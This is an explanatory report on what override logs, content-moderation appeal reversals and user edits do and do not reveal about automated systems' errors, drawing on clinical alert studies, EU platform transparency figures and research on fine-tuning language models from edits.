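Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides against the charts and judged 79.5% of them appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most alert types, however common each type was. Weighting the results by the actual number of overrides of each type gives a rate of about 87% for the hospitals as a whole. The most worrying group was overrides of new drug-allergy alerts. Only 16 of 37 were appropriate, but these alerts were so rare that they barely affect the overall rate.

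Even a specific override reason can be misleading. Slight and colleagues checked what happened after 121 overrides that the panel had accepted and for which the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The chart showed the recommended monitoring in only 43 cases (36%). The prescribers may have intended to monitor the patient and then forgotten, or they may have picked the option most likely to dismiss the alert. An analyst who relied on the selected reasons would count as monitored 78 patients who apparently were not.

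Some of the missing reasons were in the patient's chart. In 80 of the 496 cases, prescribers chose "other" and left the text box blank, but a pharmacist who read the notes found an apparent reason for 70 of them, most often that the patient had taken both drugs before. The pharmacist had to read the notes because nothing linked them to the alert.

In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues found that prescribers sometimes used the override reason to defer the decision to someone else, although other users often can't see these reasons. If nobody acts on such a note, the log shows a sensible reason for the override, but the patient still has the problem that triggered the alert.

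*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes training new systems on overrides. Poorly recorded reasons would matter even more if developers did this, because a clinician who rejects a drug as unsafe and one who has never prescribed it can leave the same entry.

### Comments that expose faulty alerts

Few override comments are useful, but some can be very useful. At Partners HealthCare, the Boston hospital group that Slight and colleagues studied, a student noticed by chance that some override comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues followed this up in *Cranky comments* by examining the 120 alert rules with at least ten comments each. For each rule, they compared up to 50 comments with the patients' charts and the rule's logic.

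They classed 62 rules as broken, meaning that an alert had fired when it should not have under the rule's own logic, and another 13 as working but in need of improvement. Together these were 27% of all active rules. The share that malfunctioned may have been higher, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer comments. However, a rule counted as broken even if it had misfired only once.

One rule warned doctors when a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors complained that the alert appeared when the patient's potassium was normal. The alert fired whenever the laboratory had stored a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number. After the hospital group corrected the rule, its alerts fell from 977 to 474 a week. Another rule, which drew the comment "you are stupid", told doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients who were already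 taking one. The drug database had filed that beta blocker, carvedilol, under a different class.

Aaron and colleagues also tested quick ways to find faulty rules. When they ranked rules by how often doctors commented, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, compared with an average of about 12 for a random ranking. When they ranked rules by the share of comments containing words or punctuation that showed irritation, 16 of the top 20 were faulty. A statistical classifier found 17 but needed far more preparation. The hospital group decided to have staff read all the comments every day.

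Override comments are harder to review when there are many of them, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 in a year. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) compared summaries of 3,919 comments on eight alerts written by GPT-4, then a leading language model, and by two physicians. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who wrote them. They found GPT-4's more complete (3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.7) and about equal in clarity, accuracy and usefulness. The summaries could only cover reasons that users had typed, and the study didn't test whether they led to better alerts.

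Counting overrides can at least show a hospital which alerts to examine. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The most frequent of these alerts reminded staff to verify a patient's medicines, and it fired if a physician opened the medicines section of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it.

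Another alert, about isolating infectious patients, suddenly became far more common in April 2023. The override counts showed when the problem began but not why, and technical staff found no error or change in the rule. Interviews revealed that it began because the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks at around that time, which changed how staff isolated patients.

### Actions outside the alert

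A doctor can accept an alert and then undo the acceptance. In Park and colleagues' sample, the log listed 200 of the 382 cases as overrides and 182 as acceptances. When they read the charts, they found that many doctors had withdrawn the order when the alert appeared and entered it again within 48 hours. Counting these cases as overrides raised the total to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were overrides.

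An earlier study of the same department used only the log and reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in the new sample. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the hospital changed its alert rules between the studies and the new study chose alerts that doctors often overrode. The reclassified cases are better evidence because they come from the same alerts.

The log can also make doctors look more dismissive than they are. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial of alerts for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed another 14.6%. But 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received treatment in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% of those whose doctors did not. The alerts appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart,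 which was often too early to decide. The most common reason for overriding was that the doctor would recheck the blood pressure. Many doctors seem to have taken the advice later, through the ordinary ordering screen.

The trial could detect this because the system also recorded when the alert would have fired for doctors in the comparison group, without showing it to them. With only the first group's override log, most of the advice would have seemed wasted.

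Some acceptances were mistakes. The team reviewed eight prescriptions that doctors had ordered through the alert and later cancelled as errors. The alert's record lists each of them as a success. In four cases, the patient had told the doctor about the error. One patient had noticed a blood pressure drug they had never taken on their medication list, and the doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding.

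An override log only has entries for alerts that fired. If a doctor spots a dangerous drug combination that the rules don't cover and chooses another drug, the log records neither the software's miss nor the doctor's correction. Sometimes a whole category of alerts disappears. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a reminder at Brigham and Women's Hospital to test the thyroid function of patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. The reminder kept working for patients with the old code, so the number of alerts fell slowly. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013, when the reminder failed to appear during a demonstration.

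The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 alerts had fired over five years. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped firing for 850 days. Someone had apparently edited the wrong rule and added conditions about sex and smoking status without filling them in, so the rule could never apply. Using the alert's normal daily rate, Wright and colleagues estimated that 176,708 reminders had failed to appear, though one child could account for several. A manager who tracked only the number of overrides might have taken the resulting fall as a good sign. The override log also doesn't show which doctors remembered the test without a reminder and which forgot it.

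Override logs also don't record what happened to the patient. Only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined harm from drugs. All five reported more harm after inappropriate overrides, but a hospital can't learn this from its alert records unless it links them to later diagnoses and test results.

### Overruling machine-learning tools

Newer machine-learning tools may produce fewer irrelevant alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that one such system, MedGuard, raised alerts on only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions and that doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts. Doctors could accept an alert by changing an inappropriate prescription or by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so the acceptance rate combines changes to treatment with changes that may only complete the paperwork.

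When a tool doesn't require an answer, most doctors don't give one. *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers emailed cancer doctors when a model predicted that a patient would soon change treatment. The doctors answered the accompanying survey for 254 of the 2,136 emails (11.9%). They disagreed with the prediction in 44 cases, which is 17% of the answers and 2% of the emails.

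The researchers reviewed the 44 disagreements by hand. These doctors mostly disagreed about borderline cases. In 27 of the 44, the scans were ambiguous or the cancer was growing slowly, and only one was a clear false alarm by the model.

A laboratory-style study can record each step of a decision and whether the result was correct. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw the AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis, which the researchers compared with the correct one. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's recommendation in 395 of these and were right in 96% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33 (32%).

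In Seoul, nearly all overrides were justified, while in the ear study about two thirds of rejections ended in a wrong diagnosis. There, professors and senior residents were right more often in their rejections (25 of 56) than junior residents were (8 of 48). A developer who assumed that every override was correct would be mostly right about the Seoul data and mostly wrong about the ear data, and could not tell this from either override rate.

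A random audit of records from ordinary care can include advice that drew no reaction. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes such an audit of an early version of AI Consult, a language-model tool that reviews clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. For 100 random cases, Penda's quality team compared the notes before the advice, the advice and the final notes. The team rated 85 of the responses good or outstanding and none unsafe, but found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice. The raters worked for the company that ran the tool, so their ratings may have been generous.

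A later version checks each visit automatically and shows a red warning if it finds a serious problem. Over the main study, the share of visits with a red warning on the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used the tool. Korom and colleagues think these clinicians had learned to avoid the problems in advance. If so, a record of accepted and overridden warnings would miss part of the tool's benefit, because no warning appears when a clinician has already avoided the problem.

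Independent physicians also compared visits by clinicians with and without the tool, and found that those who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Researchers can rarely see what experts do when a deployed tool gives a wrong answer, because they seldom know which answers were wrong. A software fault at the Allegheny County child-maltreatment hotline let them see both. In August 2016 the county gave hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for risk. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was in the top range, the tool marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

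The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by returning zero for facts that were in the database. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff made. They could do this only because the county had kept the displayed scores, since the fault could not be reproduced afterwards.

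Staff investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it should not have marked. So they were more likely to overrule the tool when it was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly marked calls.

Staff did better when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgement, since more than half of the investigated calls with an underestimated score led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigated calls in that range.

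Staff could still listen to the caller and look up the family's history, so they often had the facts the tool had lost. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and newer staff might rely on it more. So the result may not apply to people who see only an AI's output, or who have never done the task without it.

The recalculated score is also only the same model's estimate of a child's risk from corrected inputs, some of which included information that had changed since the call. Because outcomes are known only for investigated calls, the study provides more evidence about warnings staff were right to act on than about warnings they were wrong to dismiss.

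## What content moderation appeals reveal about wrong decisions

A doctor who disagrees with an alert can override it on the spot, but when an automated system takes down a Facebook post, the user has to appeal to the company to get it restored. If the appeal succeeds, the platform reverses its decision, and European law requires large platforms to publish the number of these reversals. Corrections in content moderation are therefore unusually well recorded, but many wrong decisions are never corrected.

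### From removal to reversal

On large platforms, software makes most first moderation decisions. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million items of ordinary user content in the European Union, and automated systems made 19.3 million of those removals (81%), according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Some of these systems look for copies of material Meta has already banned, and others estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule.

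According to Meta's *Appealed content*, last updated in 2022, the company notifies people when it removes their posts, and they can accept the decision or ask for another review. The post stays hidden in the meantime. It stays down if the second reviewer agrees with the removal; otherwise, another reviewer makes the final decision.

Meta restores a post only if two reviewers agree that the removal was wrong. Suppose each reviewer recognises a wrong removal 80% of the time, independently of the other. Meta would then reverse only 64% of the wrong removals that people appeal. If each reviewer also mistakenly clears 10% of the posts that do break the rules, Meta would restore only 1% of those. Reviewers with the same training probably make many of the same mistakes, so both figures would be higher in practice. Requiring two reviewers still seems to make reversals more trustworthy but to leave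 more wrong removals in place.

Many wrong removals never reach a second reviewer because the author doesn't appeal. Someone whose joke about football is removed may just post another. Others can't appeal. In 2022, Meta offered no appeals for violations with extreme safety concerns, such as child exploitation imagery. That has changed at least in part, since Facebook's 2025 report lists 55,618 complaints about removals for child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, and 25,689 restored items. Meta also warned that it might not review every appeal in busy periods.

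When a harmful post wrongly stays up, its author has no reason to complain, so a correction usually depends on somebody else reporting it. If Facebook decides to keep a reported post, the person who reported it can ask for another review. Facebook received 1.94 million such requests about ordinary content in the first half of 2025 and removed 190,252 items after them. A threat in a private group may never be reported if all the members approve of it.

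### Thirty percent of contested decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users the right to challenge platforms' moderation decisions. In its first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The figures include account suspensions and limits on posts' visibility, as well as removals.

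The 30% is a share of contested decisions, so it isn't the platforms' error rate. Two invented platforms could publish the same appeal figures and differ tenfold in how often they are wrong:

| | First platform | Second platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Appeals against right removals | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Reversals | 12,000 | 12,000 |
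| Share of appeals that end in reversal | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong removals in total | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| True error rate | 4% | 40% |

On the first platform, people appeal 37.5% of the wrong removals and fewer than 3% of the right ones. On the second, they appeal about 4% of each. Nobody could rule out the second platform from the number of removals, appeals and reversals, even though it is implausible.

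Meta's figures for wrong removals vary widely with the denominator. In the first half of 2025, the number of items Facebook restored after complaints equalled 35% of the number of complaints it received about removals. Meta also checks samples of removed content, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook worldwide, which implies that about 9% were wrong. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. These figures cover different periods and places, but they could all be accurate.

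Reversal rates vary widely between services. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, Maynard calculates that platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate, which seems to overstate what it measures. SHEIN's rate might mean that sellers appeal only when they are sure to win, or that the company restores listings readily, and neither would show that most of its removals are wrong.

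### Disputes that go outside the platform

Users who remain unhappy can take their case to an independent out-of-court body, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally. In the first half of that year, these bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission.

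One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, judges whether a decision followed the platform's own rules. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers about 10,300 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not provide the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. In the other 2,907, the centre reviewed the content and overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. The rate was 63% for posts left up, 52% for removed posts and 35% for suspended accounts, although the centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions.

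Including the default decisions would raise the overturn rate to 88%. These decisions may help to explain another of Maynard's figures, that 85.5% of out-of-court decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient with themselves. Both are possible, but a default ruling isn't evidence for either explanation.

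The centre's largest group of reviewed cases concerns posts that platforms left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The centre disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of these 1,433 cases (70%). This is good evidence that platforms sometimes leave up reported posts that break their own rules. The 70% figure can't be taken as platforms' error rate on all reported hate speech, because the people who sent these cases had chosen them with some care.

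Much of the material came from organisations that look for such posts. Of the cases the centre reviewed in which platforms had left posts up, more than 1,000 came from three civil society groups focused on hate speech, based in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium. The groups sent them partly to build datasets of failures that they could use to argue for changes. The centre sided with the Slovak group, digiQ, in 84% of its reviewed cases, and with the Polish one, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association, in 64%. Most of digiQ's cases involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed. A random sample of reported posts would contain more ordinary quarrels and mistaken reports, so the overturn rate would probably be lower. The rate also varies by type of complaint, and the centre overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up posts reported as misinformation.

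Winning doesn't guarantee a correction, because the centre's rulings are not binding. In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that was blurred as Meta's rules require. The centre ruled for the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026. But the centre had sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three civil society groups and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. An analyst who counted only posts that the platforms took down would miss nearly all of these disagreements.

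### A minimum number of wrong removals

Although reversals are a poor estimate of how many removals were wrong, they can still set a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta with no data, work out what follows. Let *D* be the number of automated removals in some defined group, *F* the number of those that were wrong, and *R* the number that the platform reversed after an appeal. If each reversal concedes a different wrong removal, the reversed removals are a subset of the wrong ones, so

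*R* ≤ *F*

*R* may fall far short of *F* if angry people appeal more than patient ones, or English speakers more than Estonian speakers, but it can't exceed *F* no matter who appeals. Correcting for verification bias, by contrast, requires assumptions about why some cases get checked and others don't.

The minimum number of wrong removals is useful if the platform has set a limit in advance. In Agarwal and colleagues' illustration, a platform makes a million removals and aims for at most 3% (30,000) to be wrong. It then reverses 47,000, so at least 4.7% were wrong. The platform can tell that it missed its target without reviewing any more removals.

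Some reversals may not be real concessions. Reviewers make mistakes, and a platform may restore a post as a gesture of goodwill. If *ε* is the share of reversals of this kind, the number of wrong removals is at least (1 − *ε*)*R*. The illustrated platform has missed its target as long as

(1 − *ε*) × 47,000 > 30,000

which holds unless *ε* is at least 36.2%. The platform could defend its record only by arguing that it had been wrong to grant more than a third of its successful appeals.

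The calculation depends on several conditions:

- Every reversal must belong to the same set of decisions as the removals, and no removal may count twice. Reversals recorded in June may concern posts removed in March.
- The second reviewer must judge the same evidence under the same version of the rules. If a user explains that a violent image comes from a news report, the removal may have been reasonable on what the system knew.
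- Both decisions must use the same standard. A platform that removes posts on a suspicion but restores them whenever a reviewer has doubts will reverse some removals that met the original standard.
- The target must apply to this set of removals, and the platform must have fixed it before seeing the results.

A decision is "wrong" here if it misapplies the platform's own rules. This definition fits almost all moderation decisions that platforms made in the first half of 2025, since 99% of them enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission. But it doesn't count a decision as an error if the platform is consistently applying a harsh rule.

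The first condition is probably the easiest to break by accident. For example, a table of restored posts may mix successful appeals with posts restored in bulk after engineers withdrew a faulty classifier. Agarwal and colleagues recommend suspecting such a mismatch first whenever reversals exceed the limit. Finding one would still be useful, because a company that can't match its reversals to its removals can't be sure which removals its published accuracy describes.

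A platform can also run the check before all the appeals have arrived, because a partial count is still a minimum. The platform in the example would pass 30,000 reversals after about 64% of its eventual total, or after 20% if that total were 150,000.

Staying below the limit proves very little about whether a platform's removals were right. The second invented platform above was wrong about 400,000 of its million removals but reversed only 12,000, or 1.2%, which is within a 3% limit. It could lower that rate further by granting fewer appeals. If only 2% of a platform's removals were open to appeal, its reversals could not exceed 3%, however bad its decisions were. Agarwal and colleagues say that such a result should count as uninformative and not as a pass.

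### The same reasoning for posts left up

Posts that a platform first leaves up and then removes after a report give a minimum number of missed violations in the same way. This limits the system's possible recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that it removes. If the system correctly removed *T* posts and the platform later confirmed *C* others as misses, then

recall ≤ *T*/(*T* + *C*)

Agarwal and colleagues consider a million removals and 140,000 confirmed misses. Even if every removal was right, recall is at most 1,000,000/1,140,000, or 87.7%. If 47,000 of the removals were wrong, the maximum falls to 87.2%. Both figures are below a recall target of 95%, and posts that nobody reported could only lower the true figure. As with removals, some later decisions may not be real concessions, in which case the formula needs a smaller *C*.

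The main difficulty is counting *T*, which must include every violation the platform removed within the category. Suppose one classifier removes hateful comments and a separate team suspends accounts that post them. An analyst who counts only the classifier's removals will undercount *T* and set the maximum recall too low. The platform could then appear to have missed a target it had met.

### Comparing reversals with an audit

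If a platform has no declared target, an analyst could compare its reversals with a random audit, in which experts check a random sample of removals. Meta estimates precision in roughly this way. According to Meta's *Precision*, reviewers label samples of removed content, sometimes with two people on each item and a third to settle disagreements. The analyst can use the audit's margin of error to calculate the largest number of wrong removals consistent with it. If the platform has already reversed more removals than that, the two figures conflict.

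Agarwal and colleagues began with this comparison and then showed that it can't detect bad moderation. Suppose the platform makes 20,000 wrong removals, the audit's upper limit is 25,000, and users win 12,000 reversals. There is no alarm because reversals are below the limit. If moderation worsens until 100,000 removals are wrong, a sound audit's upper limit also rises, say to 115,000. Reversals rise to 60,000, which is still below the limit, so there is still no alarm.

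The number of reversals can't exceed the true number of wrong removals, so it can exceed the audit's upper limit only if the audit set that limit below the true number. If the audit's method guarantees that this happens at most 2.5% of the time, the alarm will sound at most 2.5% of the time, whether 2% or 40% of removals are wrong. An alarm therefore points to an unlucky or faulty audit, or to reversals that break one of the conditions above.

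Audits are sometimes wrong. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of how common adult nudity was on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to changes in reviewers' training and working methods that affected how they labelled the samples. That estimate covers posts left up, but a change in labelling could just as easily shift an estimate of wrong removals.

The comparison can also miss a shared error. If the classifier, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misapply a rule about nudity in the same way, the audit will find few wrong removals and the reviewers will grant few appeals, so the two figures will match even though both are wrong.

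### Trying the check on published figures

To check a real platform, an outsider would need the number of removals, the number of those same removals that the platform reversed, and a target set in advance. Facebook's main totals don't meet these requirements because, as Meta notes, complaints and restores may concern content counted in earlier reports. Facebook restored 786,034 items after complaints in the first half of 2025, which is 3.3% of the 23.8 million it removed, but that percentage isn't a reliable minimum for the share of removals that were wrong.

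Meta also publishes a figure that comes closer to an error rate, the automation overturn rate. Of the items on Facebook and Instagram that automated systems acted on between January and June 2025, Meta had restored 4.1% by the end of July. Because the restores belong to the same set of decisions, this figure can serve as a minimum error rate if all the restores corrected mistakes. Meta acknowledges that some did not. Its *Restored content* gives the example of a post that Meta removes because of a malicious link and restores once the link is safe. If a quarter of the restores were of this kind, the minimum would be 3.1%. There is no declared target to compare either figure with.

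For ordinary content on Facebook, Meta breaks the rate down by language: 5.9% for Slovenian, 10.7% for English and 23.1% for Italian. If fewer than 10% of the automated decisions in Italian were wrong, more than half of the restores were not corrections. A single mass restore could explain that, but the report doesn't say whether there was one. The Slovenian rate may be lower because the systems make fewer mistakes in that language or because its speakers appeal less often, so it doesn't show that moderation is better there. The 5.9% is a minimum, and the true error rate could be much higher, for example 30%.

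TikTok's figures are even harder to interpret, because the company changed how it measures accuracy. Its *DSA Transparency report* for September 2023 gives an error rate of about 6%, measured as the share of videos and ads that TikTok reinstated after an appeal. The next report, *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023*, gives a rate of 1.4%, measured as the share of original decisions that TikTok overturned, and covers a wider range of automated decisions. Because of these changes, the lower rate is not good evidence that TikTok's systems improved.

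Under the second definition, a decision counts as accurate unless TikTok overturns it, so a wrong removal that nobody appeals counts as accurate. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform that measures accuracy from complaint outcomes can raise the reported figure by granting fewer complaints. No one can use reversals to test such a figure, because it was calculated from them.

TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) says TikTok reported 91.8% for the second half, when platforms first had to use a common template. Taken literally, these figures show another jump, with the error rate rising from 0.8% to 8.2%. It seems more likely that TikTok changed what it measured, though the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell.

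Even the number of moderation decisions can be in doubt. Trujillo and colleagues compared the new reports with the EU's public database, to which platforms must submit a statement for each decision. TikTok reported taking 258.7 million actions on its own initiative to enforce its terms, but the database had only 169.2 million. LinkedIn reported 4.01 million, but the database had 0.15 million. The reports and the database are supposed to describe the same activity, so when they differ, an outsider can't tell which total to compare the reversals with.

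The common template requires platforms to report precision and recall and to explain how they calculated them, but not to set a target. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms declare a target for each defined group of decisions and publish it with the reversals for that group. They concede that a company would be tempted to choose a target too lenient to miss.

### Who appeals, and whether the models learn from it

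Little public evidence shows who appeals. In the first half of 2025, complaints about Facebook's spam removals equalled 3.6% of those removals, compared with 23% for bullying and harassment. Some complaints concern earlier removals, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. A spammer with hundreds of accounts may not bother to contest one lost post, while someone accused of bullying may care a great deal. The platforms' reports don't show whether people who appeal differ from those who don't in age, education or how often the removal was right.

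Platforms also discourage some appeals by suspending people who repeatedly submit unfounded complaints, which the DSA allows. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. If some of those people later had valid complaints, their cases would be missing too. Agarwal and colleagues note that unequal participation can't make the minimum too high, but that groups who appeal less get less protection from the check.

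It is also unclear whether platforms train their models on reversals. Meta says it uses reviewers' labelling decisions to train and refine its technology. It describes a different use for appeals. It monitors how many people file them and how many succeed, and engineers may investigate if the numbers look abnormal. They might then recheck an entry in the list of banned material, send a sample of an AI tool's decisions to human reviewers, or retire the tool. TikTok says human moderation provides feedback to its models, and some of its moderators decide appeals, but it doesn't say whether a successful appeal becomes a training example.

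If reversals enter training, a language or category with few appeals will contribute few corrections, however many mistakes the software makes there. Meta has other sources of labels that don't depend on users' complaints. Before fully launching a moderation tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and reviewers check what it would have done. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and reviewers.

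## Recorded corrections that teach the wrong lesson

Storing every correction and training the next model on them would fix the mistake of treating silence as approval. In the refund example, the company would link each draft to the letter the worker finally sent, so a change from five days to fourteen would count as a correction. But people change texts for many reasons, and training on some of those changes makes a model worse.

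### Three ways to use an edit

An edit shows what the person ended up with, that the person preferred it to the draft, and how much work the change took. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analyse a training method for each:

- Imitation trains the model to produce the edited text from the original request.
- Preference learning makes the edited text more likely relative to the draft.
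- Cost learning trains a second model to predict how many changes a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to steer the first model towards drafts that need few.

Their main proofs assume that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse, and that any edit has at least some chance *γ* of producing the ideal text in one go. It follows that

distance of edited texts from the ideal ≤ (1 − *γ*) × distance of drafts from the ideal

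Distance here measures how differently two sources distribute their answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the drafts are 0.6 from the ideal. If *γ* is 0.9, the edited texts are at most 0.06 away, and a model that imitates them will do well. If people usually fix one thing and leave the rest, so that *γ* is 0.1, the edited texts may still be 0.54 away. More data won't help, because it only makes the model better at imitating partly corrected texts.

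Preference learning avoids this limit, since even a small edit shows which direction is better. But it needs drafts varied enough to cover the kinds of text the trained model might write. Cost learning needs the least data when drafts are varied enough and the cost is easy to predict.

Misra and colleagues tested imitation and preference learning on summaries and emails, using a language model to simulate the user. A thorough user edited for every item on a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting, while a partial user edited for only some of them. The table shows the number of word changes the thorough user made to each trained model's drafts, divided by draft length.

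| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Separate models, chosen during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped a lot with summaries when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. The method in the last row keeps the separately trained models and gradually favours the one whose output users edit least. It never came first, but it never did very badly. Its largest gap from the best method was 0.159, almost the same as the 0.161 for training one model both ways. Misra and colleagues did not test cost learning, which they found hard to implement.

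The refund example shows another weakness of cost learning. Changing "five" to "fourteen" alters one word, while making the opening friendlier might alter twenty, so the size of the edit makes the serious error look trivial.

The simulated users edited only for style and format. Real users also add facts, and those facts may come from sources the AI could not see.

### What doctors add to clinical notes

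Some doctors use an AI scribe, which listens to the visit and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to edit and sign. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, analysed 30,000 such visits, covering more than 50 specialties in the United States. All of them have worked at Abridge AI, a company that makes these tools. They sort edits along three lines:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical content** | Clinical: "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Non-clinical: paragraphs become bullet points |
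| **Support in the AI's input** | Grounded: adds a diagnosis that the draft missed in earlier notes | Ungrounded: adds a test result that the AI never received |
| **Who would want it** | Global: corrects a wrong dose | Personal: "year old" becomes "y.o." |

Clinical edits may correct an error, add missing information, cut unnecessary text, make a statement more specific or change how certain it sounds. An edit may be right even if nothing in the AI's input supports it, because the doctor may have examined the patient or spoken to a nurse.

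Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. A tagging program built on a language model flagged 57% of the notes. One team member reviewed 20 visits by hand and found 80% of the flags correct, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). With only 20 visits reviewed, the share of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. Any ungrounded edits the program missed would raise the estimate.

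Because the real notes are private, the team built a partly artificial dataset from 5,821 hospital admissions in MIMIC-III, a public collection of medical records. Three small open models drafted a summary of each patient's stay from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited the draft's medical content to match the summary a clinician had written for that patient, and afterward edited the style to match. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable. In 21, the new content agreed with the clinician's summary, and the other four did not change any medical content.

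The team trained each model to imitate the edited summaries. The table shows how closely the medical terms in each trained model's summaries matched those in the clinicians' own summaries (from 0 to 1), and how accurate the model's summaries were given the patient's earlier notes (from 1 to 5).

| Model | Match before | Match after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 | 0.359 | 2.32 | 2.14 |
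| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 | 0.380 | 3.39 | 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 | 0.363 | 2.92 | 1.95 |

All three models became better at covering what clinicians cover but worse at limiting themselves to what the notes support. A developer who measured only how closely the models matched clinicians would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

The remedy was to filter the edits first. The tagging program split each edited summary into separate changes, labelled them and undid the unwanted ones. One filter undid ungrounded clinical edits, and a stricter one also undid personal edits. With either filter, the models still generally matched clinicians better than before, and lost little or no accuracy. Qwen's summaries grew from about 109 words to 220 with the first filter and 177 with the stricter one, so it didn't stay accurate just by writing less. For Qwen and Llama, the stricter filter kept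 the summaries closest to the notes, but the first filter gave larger gains in matching clinicians, so some of the edits labelled personal were apparently useful.

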